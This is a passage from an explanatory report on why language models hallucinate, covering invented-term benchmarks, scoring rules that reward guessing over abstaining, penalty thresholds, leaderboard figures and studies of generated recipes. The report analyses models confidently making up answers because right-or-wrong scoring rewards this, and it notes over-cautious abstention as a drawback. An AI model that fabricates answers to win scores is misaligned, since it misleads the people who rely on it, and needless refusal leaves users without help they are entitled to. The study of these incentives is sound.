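The six models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The overall rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B but 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The results for a smaller set of invented terms show how much the type of question matters.

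| Hallucination rate on invented terms (%) | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |

Jung and Gonen attribute the gap between questions about existence and questions about meaning to presupposition, since asking what something means takes for granted that it exists. That is probably part of the reason, but the questions differ in other ways. A model can safely answer "no" when asked whether something exists, and even random answers would be right half the time. There is no such safe answer to a question about meaning, and any guess counts as a hallucination. It is also possible to make a sensible guess at what many of the invented terms mean. "Levamisole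 dermatitis" isn't in Dolma, but levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a pharmacist might well offer a definition.

The figures for dates support the same conclusion. "When did the term originate?" presupposes that the term exists just as much as "What does it mean?" does, yet Llama and Gemini rarely made up a date. When the subject was an invented event, work or place, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated about 29% of the time both on questions about existence and on questions about meaning.

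Larger models didn't reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucinations mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model invented meanings for 51% of the terms, almost twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter model.

The benchmark would matter less if models treated invented concepts as a special case, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts, both rare ones (at most 15 appearances in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare concepts (0.755) and weakly with those for common ones (0.322). A model that readily explains invented terms is thus likely to answer readily about rare real ones. The correlation concerns only willingness to answer, so it doesn't show how many answers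 about rare concepts were wrong.

### Which names are riskiest

If a shortage of training examples were the whole explanation, the strangest names should cause the most hallucinations. A familiarity signal changes this prediction, because a model hallucinates only when it answers:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = (1 - a) \times w$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions the model abstains on, and $w$ is the share of its answers that are wrong. The following numbers are invented.

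| Name in the question | Abstains ($a$) | Answers that are wrong ($w$) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Familiar, but with few stored facts | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Strange | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

$w$ rises with each row of the table because examples become scarcer. The familiarity signal raises $a$ sharply for the strange name, so the risk is greatest in the middle row. In code, a rarely used option of `requests` would belong in that row, and `tidefetch` in the last. For recipes, the middle row might hold an obscure regional version of a famous dish.

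The contrast between Karpathy and Batson fits this pattern but is only one example. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which struggled with niche items but abstained more often on completely fabricated ones. Fame alone does not explain the errors, however. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer errors in a choice between two scientists when the wrong one was more famous.

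The prediction holds only for models that abstain. The Polish models answered almost everything, so $a$ was close to zero for every kind of name, and strange names would be the riskiest for them. The same is largely true of Gemma 3 12B. The signal is also a matter of degree. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that a model's internal activity separated obscure real names from common ones with a score of 0.993, so a half-familiar name need not produce the same activity as a famous one.

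### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

The wording of a question doesn't change how often a fact appeared in the training data, so an effect of wording needs a different explanation. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small open model, on 25 false statements in several wordings. One question asked how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. When questions took the falsehood for granted like this, it remained in 18 of 25 answers. It remained in 3 when the prompt stated it openly and then asked for the truth, and in 1 when the prompt put it as a leading question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reviews earlier research on health questions, which also found that models agreed with false claims more often when the wording presupposed them more strongly.

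These results show that a model can have the right fact and still base its answer on a wrong one. They are weaker evidence for a faulty familiarity signal, because next-token prediction alone would have a similar effect. In ordinary writing, a question about when something was founded is usually followed by a date, whether or not the writer checked that the thing exists. The request about `dotenv-vault-lite` combined a name that resembles those of real packages with the assumption that the package could be installed.

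### How far the findings extend

The detailed studies of mechanisms cover a few small models and mostly short questions about named people, films and places. These studies did not trace a familiarity signal while a model wrote a recipe or a program. A request for an acorn-flour cookie recipe combines familiar words in an unusual way but contains no unfamiliar name, so a signal that responds to names might not detect the gap in the model's knowledge. An unfamiliar library is closer to the cases already studied, because its name appears in the request.

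Using the signal more aggressively would also have drawbacks. In PhantomBench, the models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on real ones too. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that declines whenever familiarity is low will withhold more answers about obscure things that do exist. Training models to challenge the assumptions in a question can also backfire. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that ordinary question answering gets worse when models do this unreliably.

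## The third explanation: models are rewarded for guessing

A model may detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer confidently. The third explanation is that developers have unintentionally encouraged this. Most of their tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one with the same knowledge that says "I don't know".

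In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know".

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a question has $n$ plausible answers, at least one of which is right, and the model assigns probability $p_i$ to answer $i$ being right. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0.

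1. The expected score for giving answer $i$ is $1 \times p_i + 0 \times (1 - p_i) = p_i$.
2. The expected score for abstaining is 0.
3. Since at least one answer is right, the probabilities add up to at least 1, so the largest of them is at least $1/n$.
4. The best guess therefore has an expected score of at least $1/n$, which is always more than 0.

Guessing scores better than abstaining however little the model knows. OpenAI gives the example of a birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 10,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses would earn about 27 points and produce about 9,970 false dates, while a model that abstains would earn no points.

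Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential tests score a model for declining to answer, and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for it. WildBench uses language models to grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points and a fair response that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model can still score better by inventing something than by admitting ignorance. SWE-bench, a programming test with 2,294 problems from real software projects, gives zero to both a faulty repair and an admission that the model couldn't fix the problem.

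On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it left 63.2% unanswered. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Developers compare versions of a model by their test scores and keep the data and methods that raise those scores. Post-training can also use right-or-wrong scores to train the model directly. If a program earns a reward only when it passes its unit tests, a model that guesses a parameter name will sometimes be rewarded, but one that answers "I can't find the name of this parameter" never will. OpenAI compares the models to students who are always taking an exam and never learn, as people do outside school, that admitting doubt can be worthwhile.

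The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. OpenAI also accepts that tests do not directly cause hallucinations.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Taking points away for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if its expected score is above zero:

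$$p - L(1 - p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1 + L} = t$$

The threshold $t$ is the confidence above which answering gives the model a higher expected score than not answering. The results for a model with 70% confidence are as follows.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | Answer |
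| 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20 | Abstain |

A test can give $t$ points for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer, instead of penalising errors. Subtracting $t$ from the scores 1, $t$ and 0, then dividing by $1 - t$, gives 1, 0 and $-L$, where $L = t/(1 - t)$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, so the two rules reward the same behaviour. A penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know".

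Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the scoring rule in the question, and call this an open rubric. A closed rubric leaves the rule out, so nothing in the question shows whether the examiner wants a best guess or only high-confidence answers.

The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues note that overstating an elevator's capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. If a model writing a recipe is unsure whether a soup traditionally comes with dill or parsley, a wrong guess does little harm. A penalty of 0.1 might be reasonable, which sets the threshold at only 9%. Guessing the time for preserving green beans in jars is far more serious, because too short a time can leave alive the spores that cause botulism, which can be fatal. With a penalty of 999,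 the threshold is 99.9%, so a model that is 70% sure should leave the time out and refer the cook to a tested source.

Even a penalty chosen for each question is crude. Preserving beans for too long makes them soft, but too short a time can kill someone, so the penalty should depend on which wrong answer the model gives. The most useful response may also be a recipe that is complete except for the preserving time and says that it is missing. Right-or-wrong scoring usually gives no credit for such a partial answer.

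### Answering twice

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule affects which version of a model looks better. In February 2026 they asked four frontier models the SimpleQA questions: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. One question is in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Another model, GPT-4.1, marked each response as right, wrong or not an answer.

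They compared the models' normal responses with a simple method for reducing hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees the question and both responses, and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the software returns the first response. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

The invented oven temperatures from the first section show why this works and how it also discards some right answers. For the chocolate chip cookies, where the model gives 350 °F a probability of 0.85, two independent answers agree about 74% of the time. If only 350 °F is right, keeping only answers that agree lowers the share of right answers from 85% to 72%, and the share of wrong ones from 15% to 1.5%. For the acorn-flour cookies, two answers agree only 22% of the time, and wrong answers fall from 83% to 19%. The method can't catch an error that the model repeats,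 and nearly half of the remaining wrong answers come from the model answering 350 °F twice.

In the table of results, each cell gives the average score without the method, then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, $L = 0$ (ordinary accuracy) | Rule not stated, $L = 1$ | Rule stated, $L = 0$ | Rule stated, $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
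| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It also lowered the error rates. The score at $L = 1$ is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the error rate. GPT-5's errors fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Across the four models, the method removed roughly two to four errors for every right answer it lost, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

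When the question stated the rule, the method won for every model at both penalties. Abstaining can't help at $L = 0$, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the last step there with a prompt to pick the better of the two responses. The gain of 1 or 2 points at $L = 0$ therefore comes from choosing between two attempts, not from abstaining.

At $L = 1$, the method did better even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty made more difference to the models' normal responses. That alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 had left about a third of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the instructions told it to guess. These models can adjust how often they abstain, at least when they are told the penalty for an error.

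They didn't adjust enough for higher penalties. With $L$ at 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. A threshold is useful only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. At $L = 3$, a model that puts its chance of being right at 80% but is right only 60% of the time will answer, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. That failure is closer to the second explanation, because the model misjudges its own accuracy.

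### Current error and abstention rates

One public ranking already scores wrong answers below abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ranking's test of factual recall and cites the argument about guessing as a reason for the penalty. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to $L = 1$. The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering, but not cooking.

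The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version launched in October 2026. It also reports a "hallucination rate" with a particular definition:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, not the chance that any given answer is wrong. Two leading models show how much this matters: Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score at the start of November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy. Two of the figures for each model come from Artificial Analysis's headline results, and the others in the table are calculated from them. Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

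| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right but has a hallucination rate of about 69%. If we count only fully right and wrong answers, about a quarter of its answers are wrong, compared with about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

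The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 9 points with no penalty, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads once the penalty exceeds roughly 0.5. At a penalty of $L = 3$, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon about 45 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right.

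System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, show more mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, without web search, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the scale above. A month after Anthropic published that figure, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which probably explains much of the difference from 46. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The two models' net scores were too close to separate, but Mythos 5.1 would have ranked higher on accuracy alone.

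An earlier Anthropic model was more cautious on a different test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of a set of multilingual factual questions wrongly and said it was unsure about 55.2%, so it answered at most a third of them correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. These cases aren't a random sample, so the results can't be compared with rates on a fixed test.

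Scoring is also changing outside tests of factual recall. Artificial Analysis runs a 120-task legal test that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. Under this rule, a model can often score better by leaving out a doubtful detail.

### Objections to the incentive argument

People who ask for a recipe don't add that a wrong answer will lose three points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated scoring rule are closer to ordinary use. They suggest that tests with such questions could set penalties to match the harm an error would do, although assessing that harm is difficult. Their experiment shows that models abstain more when someone states the penalty for an error. It doesn't show that a model would identify a question about preserving beans as more dangerous than one about a garnish, a distinction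 cooks need it to make.

Rewarding caution can also go too far. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the Artificial Analysis ranking, at 1%. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have a rate of zero and be useless. OpenAI points out that having less knowledge can make it easier to abstain, since a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a Māori question, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

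However, abstaining doesn't always mean losing many right answers. When GPT-5-mini was instructed to guess on the SimpleQA questions, its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible. OpenAI released this model even though its ordinary accuracy was lower than o4-mini's, which suggests that developers consider more than accuracy scores.

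The incentive argument also doesn't explain the gaps in a model's knowledge. Under the statistical lower bound, a calibrated model makes errors after pretraining alone, before anyone has rewarded it for an answer. Better scoring would mainly make a model abstain more often. It might also make the remaining answers more accurate, if the model learned to withhold its weakest guesses, but it wouldn't supply the missing facts. A model that declined to guess the parameter name in `tidefetch` would avoid a hallucination, but the programmer would still have to look up `max_wait`.

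## Do recipes get worse as requests move away from common dishes?

Recipes probably do get worse as requests move away from common dishes, but there is little evidence. Most studies of generated recipes evaluate only the text, and the people who have cooked the recipes are mostly journalists and bloggers.

If a shortage of training examples causes most bad recipes, a model should do well on dishes with thousands of published recipes and make mistakes on unusual dishes, in the details that few recipes mention. A familiarity signal for names may not prevent these mistakes, because many unusual requests, such as one for a gluten-free sponge cake, contain only familiar names.

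### Ingredients from 360 web pages

*On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (Kvapil and Fajčík, 2025) compares recipes by Mixtral, an open model from 2023, with recipes on the web. The study used 20 dishes, ranging from garlic bread and paella to lagman, an Uzbek noodle dish, and collected 18 web pages for each. Seven annotators spent 148 hours searching those 360 pages for the ingredients and cooking actions in Mixtral's recipes.

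Only 8 of the 247 ingredients never had an exact match. Three of the eight had no match of any kind: the allspice in leberkäse (a Bavarian meat loaf), the black beans in chilli con carne and the whole milk in chocolate mousse. When Kvapil and Fajčík searched again with the missing ingredient added to the query, they found a suitable recipe every time. They conclude that Mixtral uses only ingredients that appeared in its training data.

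That goes too far, because a search for chilli with black beans is almost certain to find a match, and a page on the web isn't necessarily in the training data. Recipes written by people would probably have passed the same test, but the study didn't include any. The study does show that Mixtral's ingredient lists were conventional, since for most dishes about five web pages together contained nearly all the ingredients.

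The comparison also ignored quantities, so a bread recipe with ten times too much salt would have matched perfectly. Before the comparison, Kvapil and Fajčík had Mixtral write five recipes for each dish and kept the one with the fewest obvious faults, such as advice to dry grated cucumber with a paper towel, which would fall apart. This selection can hide a high failure rate. If a model botches 40% of its recipes for a dish and the failures are independent, all five attempts fail only about 1% of the time, but a cook who asks once still has a 40% chance of a bad recipe.

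The cooking actions matched slightly less well, and 29 of them (8%) had no exact match. An unmatched action can still be sound: 12 of the 29 came from fettuccine Alfredo, because Mixtral's recipe included instructions for making fresh pasta and all the web pages used ready-made pasta.

Two failures outside the final 20 recipes are more revealing. Both involved svíčková, a Czech dish of beef in a creamy sauce. In one, Mixtral told the cook to cut the meat into cubes, but Czech cooks leave it whole and slice it before serving. Beef stews usually call for cubes, so the model seems to have followed the more common pattern. Kvapil and Fajčík also suspect a lack of knowledge. In the other, Mixtral continued the user's request instead of answering it. It wrote "I don't know how to make svíčková" and then asked for a walkthrough, so the statement was not an abstention.

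The other failure was a recipe for tzatziki, a common dish, so rarity can't explain it. Mixtral got stuck in a loop of instructions to stir in half a cup of chopped beets, then half a cup of sweet potato, then asparagus, and so on.

### A Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous

To prevent loops like this, developers can apply a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. This penalty makes the results of the largest study of unusual recipe requests harder to interpret.

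Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, asked eight open models to adapt 500 dishes to other countries. They compared the resulting 1.3 million recipes with adaptations of the same dishes that people had published, from 19 countries per dish on average. Several of their measures use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the word frequencies $P$ in recipes for the original dish with the word frequencies $Q$ in an adaptation:

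$$D(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts share no words. Two texts of two words each, with one word in common, have a divergence of 0.5.

When people adapt a dish from another country, their recipes tend to differ more from the original the further apart the two countries are in values, language, religion or geography. The models' recipes did not follow this pattern on the two measures where it was strongest in people's recipes. On one of those, which counts new combinations of words, the correlation was reversed for all eight models. They did follow it on a cruder measure, the share of words that appear or disappear.

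The models' recipes also differed more from the reference recipes than people's did, even for the dish's own country, and moving to a more distant country made little further difference. By this standard, recipes don't get steadily worse as requests become more unusual. But different wording isn't necessarily a fault, since a good couscous recipe can use words that home cooks seldom write.

In one example, people's Jamaican couscous recipes combined Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while the model's left out most of the Moroccan ones. Across all recipes, the models relied heavily on onion, garlic, salt and oil. They also put the wrong country in the title in 15–40% of cases, even when the prompt named the right one. They often substituted China for Taiwan or Japan, and Morocco for Tunisia. This resembles the PopQA result, where models that lacked an answer gave the most common one of the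 right type.

However, the losses don't closely match how well documented a cuisine is. Among the six models that reliably wrote full recipes, recipes for original dishes retained on average 85% of the reference ingredients for the Caribbean, 79% for both Africa and Europe, and 70% for the Middle East. If documentation in English were decisive, Europe should have scored well above the Caribbean.

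### Did the repetition penalty spoil the recipes?

Carichon and colleagues told eight language models to use only the ingredients that the models themselves had listed. They report that all eight models struggled to use their own lists properly. A recipe is defective if, for example, it lists allspice but has no step for adding it. The models did worse when adapting a dish to another country, and for some, the share of properly used ingredients then fell below 20%.

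The researchers had set a penalty of 1.4 on repeated tokens, though, and recipes need repetition because each ingredient appears in the list and again in the steps. In its usual form, the penalty divides the score of any token that has already appeared by 1.4 if that score is positive, before the software converts the scores into probabilities.

Suppose "butter" is on the ingredient list. At the step where the cook adds it, the model gives "butter" a score of 10 and "margarine" a score of 8. These numbers are invented.

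| | Score for "butter" | Score for "margarine" | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 8 | "butter", by a factor of 7.4 |
| Penalty of 1.4 | 7.1 | 8 | "margarine", by a factor of 2.4 |

The researchers used a sampling temperature of zero, so the software would always choose "margarine", and the finished recipe would have butter in the ingredient list and margarine in the method. By favouring new words, the repetition penalty could also inflate the divergence scores. In vLLM, the software that ran the models, the standard penalty also applies to words in the prompt, so it could even discourage a model from repeating the name of the country.

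The penalty may have made adaptations worse than other recipes, even though it applied to every recipe, because it most easily reverses choices that were already close, and an unfamiliar adaptation probably contains more of those. Two of the eight models also averaged only 61 and 66 tokens per recipe, which leaves little room to mention every ingredient. The 20% figure is therefore poor evidence of how a current assistant would handle the same request. Repeating the experiment without the penalty would be much more informative.

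### Regional dishes in photographs

Newer models have a similar problem with regional cooking, at least when they have to recognise it. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with four-option questions about photographs of dishes and cooking steps. Leading models scored 94–97% on standard tasks, such as matching a dish to its description. But eight models scored only 38–56% when they had to pick the Chinese regional cuisine a dish came from. Guessing would score 25%, and the majority answer from a group of people was right 69% of the time.

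Average accuracy at identifying where a dish came from using a photograph was 78% for Sichuan dishes and 19% for dishes from Anhui, a less famous cuisine. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to appearance rather than rarity. Red chilli oil makes Sichuan food easy to recognise, while accuracy was only about 30% for Shandong cuisine, which is historically prestigious but visually plain. When the researchers replaced the photographs with dish names, the three models they tested scored 67–70%. The models had learned where many of the dishes came from but couldn't apply this to photographs.

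This is encouraging for cooks who type the name of a dish. But none of the questions required a recipe, and a model can correctly identify a braised ham as a dish from Anhui and still get the braising time wrong.

### The same recipes with a different training loss

The number of training examples isn't the only thing that determines how well a model learns a recipe. Because cross-entropy weighs an oven temperature no more heavily than the word "and", Ottoborgo and colleagues tested whether a different loss would reduce errors. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 5,000 recipes for pasta, rice and sandwiches. One version used cross-entropy alone, and another used a mixture of three losses:

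$$L = 0.6\,L_{\text{CE}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{Dice}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{Topo}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. $L_{\text{Dice}}$ measures how well the predicted and correct tokens overlap as sets, which helps with rare but important tokens. $L_{\text{Topo}}$ compares the whole predicted ingredient list with the correct one, using the model's numerical representations of the tokens. It penalises a replacement with a similar meaning less than an unrelated one.

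A home cook, a pastry chef and a baker each compared recipes from the two versions for 64 dishes, making 192 judgements in all. They flagged errors in 24.0% of judgements for cross-entropy alone and 7.8% for the mixture.

| Type of error | Cross-entropy alone | Mixed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched steps | 14 | 2 |
| Missing ingredient | 14 | 3 |
| Wrong quantity | 13 | 2 |
| Absurd step or ingredient | 4 | 0 |
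| Wrong temperature | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong time | 3 | 7 |

Both versions were trained on the same recipes, so missing examples can't explain the improvement. A model may be trained on enough pasta recipes and still give too little weight to the quantities in them. But errors in cooking times rose from 3 to 7. These numbers are small, and the three judges read the recipes without cooking them. The dishes were all of familiar types, so the experiment can't show what happens with rare ones.

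Ottoborgo and colleagues also scored the recipes automatically. Temperature precision rose from 61.9% to 67.9%, and time precision from 52.1% to 62.0%. The software compared each recipe with a single reference recipe, so a temperature or time that didn't match wasn't necessarily wrong. For example, a pasta bake that spends 30 minutes in the oven could lose marks because the reference has 40 minutes at a lower heat. A larger Qwen model with no recipe training scored 81.7% on temperature.

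Some of the training material was doubtful. The researchers added 235 cooking questions, and in one printed example, which scales a carbonara from two servings to four, the answer doubles the pasta but leaves the cheese, egg yolks and cured pork unchanged.

### From a sponge cake to a vegan, gluten-free one

A request can also move away from common dishes by adding conditions to a familiar one. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models as Sous Chefs* that GPT-3.5 tended to revert to the plain version. Its recipe for mini apple pies made one large pie. Its "paleo paella" used cauliflower florets instead of cauliflower chopped to the size of rice. For a low-fat, dairy-free clam chowder, it often chose coconut milk, which is dairy-free but high in fat. When the prompt included the original ingredient list, the model correctly used soy or rice milk. Hwang and colleagues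 didn't count these errors, and the model is several generations old.

Current models still differ in how well they choose substitutes. *FLAVOURBENCH* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026) tested 27 models on 534 tasks. In each, the model picked three of eight ingredients to replace or accompany another ingredient, or to meet a dietary limit. The best model scored 65.1 out of 100, while random choices would average about 31. In one task, a low-scoring model replaced Boursin, a soft cheese, with fromage blanc, quail egg and goose egg, which earned 15 points. Nobody cooked anything, and the scores come from a computer model of how ingredients relate to each other, so they measure agreement with that computer model rather than how the food tastes.

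Two reasonable substitutions in a cake recipe can fail together. A standard sponge has 200 g each of wheat flour, sugar, butter and egg, with two teaspoons of baking powder, and bakes at 350 °F (180 °C) for about 25 minutes. Many published recipes use similar proportions, so a model has plenty of examples to draw on for every line.

The vegan version needs replacements for the butter and eggs. Butter is about 80% fat, so 160 g of oil supplies the same amount of fat. The eggs are harder to replace because they contribute about 150 g of water and 25 g of protein, which sets in the oven. Some vegan recipes use ground flaxseed and water, while others leave the eggs out and get more lift from vinegar and bicarbonate of soda. These methods need different amounts of liquid, so a model that combines the flaxseed from one recipe with the liquid from another may write a recipe for a batter that is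 too wet. But vegan sponges are common, and the wheat flour still provides gluten to help hold the cake together.

Removing the wheat as well takes away that support. Bakers usually add a binder such as xanthan gum or psyllium, but the right amount of water varies. *Effect of Hydration on Gluten-Free Breads Made with Hydroxypropyl Methylcellulose* used the same weight of three binders and set the water separately. "Gluten-free flour" can also mean ingredients that behave very differently. *Defining Amaranth, Buckwheat and Quinoa Flour Levels in Gluten-Free Bread* reports a crumb firmness of 7.2 newtons for 60% amaranth and 40% rice flour, but 16.4 newtons for 85% buckwheat and 15% rice.

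Even similar gluten-free cakes can need different baking times. The cakes in *The impact of different levels of oat β-glucan and water* and *Evaluation of Modified Atmosphere Packaging in Combination with Active Packaging* used almost the same blend of rice flour, corn flour and starches. Both were raised with yeast and contained egg equal to a quarter of the weight of the flour and starch. Both baked at 160 °C (320 °F), but the first took 25 minutes and the second took 40.

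| Detail | Standard | Vegan | Vegan and gluten-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 200 g wheat flour | Unchanged | A blend, with no standard composition |
| Structure | Egg and gluten | Gluten and an egg replacement | A binder that suits the blend |
| Liquid | Mostly from the eggs | Depends on the egg replacement | Depends on the replacement, the blend and the binder |
| Raising agent | 2 tsp baking powder | Similar, or bicarbonate with an acid | Uncertain, because the batter holds gas differently |
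| Baking | 25 minutes at 350 °F | Usually similar | Little direct support for any one time |

A model can learn from many recipes to replace eggs with flaxseed in a cake that contains wheat, or to replace wheat with a gluten-free blend in a cake that contains eggs. If it makes both changes without adjusting anything else, the recipe reads well but the cake may collapse, because many vegan cakes depend on gluten and many gluten-free cakes depend on eggs.

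Small losses of accuracy on each detail also add up, as they do in a program that needs several exact names. If errors in these five details are independent, a model that gets each detail right 99% of the time will get all five right in 95% of recipes, but a model that gets each right 80% of the time will do so in only 33%. These figures are illustrative. A capable model may have learned from existing good recipes for vegan, gluten-free cakes, or may work out that the batter needs a stronger binder. We can use this example to predict where errors should appear, but we would have to bake the recipes to find out how often they do.

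### What happened when people cooked the recipes

Kitchen tests only loosely support that prediction. In 2022 the food website Tasty baked a chocolate cake from a recipe by GPT-3. It came out fine but lost a blind tasting to a food writer's cake, according to Michigan Public (2024). A year later, chefs at the website World of Vegan tried more than 100 recipes from ChatGPT and judged only one a success, the cauliflower tacos. Gizmodo said the chocolate cupcakes looked like a crater. These results fit the idea that vegan baking is harder for a model than a standard cake, but the two tests had different testers, models and standards.

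America's Test Kitchen ran a more careful comparison in 2024, using chocolate chip cookies because small changes to the ingredients have large effects. Its chief content officer, Dan Souza, compared the company's own recipe with recipes from ChatGPT and an app called DishGen, LAist reported. The two AI recipes were nearly identical. Michigan Public (2024) reported that tasters found the AI cookies "pretty good but a little boring". When Souza tried a ChatGPT variation meant to be chewier, the cookies came out too chewy. Of these tests, this one comes closest to comparing a common recipe with a modified version of itself, but it involved only one modification of one recipe.

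Later tests have had mixed results. In Carleton College's *Can AI Bake?*, judges tasted cookies from a contest with 14 AI recipes, many based on odd prompts. Lavender and lemon cookies won, while ginger and mint ones came last, just behind a no-bake combination of miso, sumac and lime. Unusual flavours evidently didn't guarantee failure, but the contest had no plain cookies for comparison, so we can't tell whether unusual flavours made failure more likely.

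Recipes for common baked goods can also go wrong. A recipe developer at Sugar Spun Run found that ChatGPT's blueberry muffins baked for too long and had a dense crumb. She preferred her own, though she knew which muffins were hers. In TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode's sous-chef ability by baking banana bread*, the reviewer's high-protein loaf turned out better and tasted much like others of its kind.

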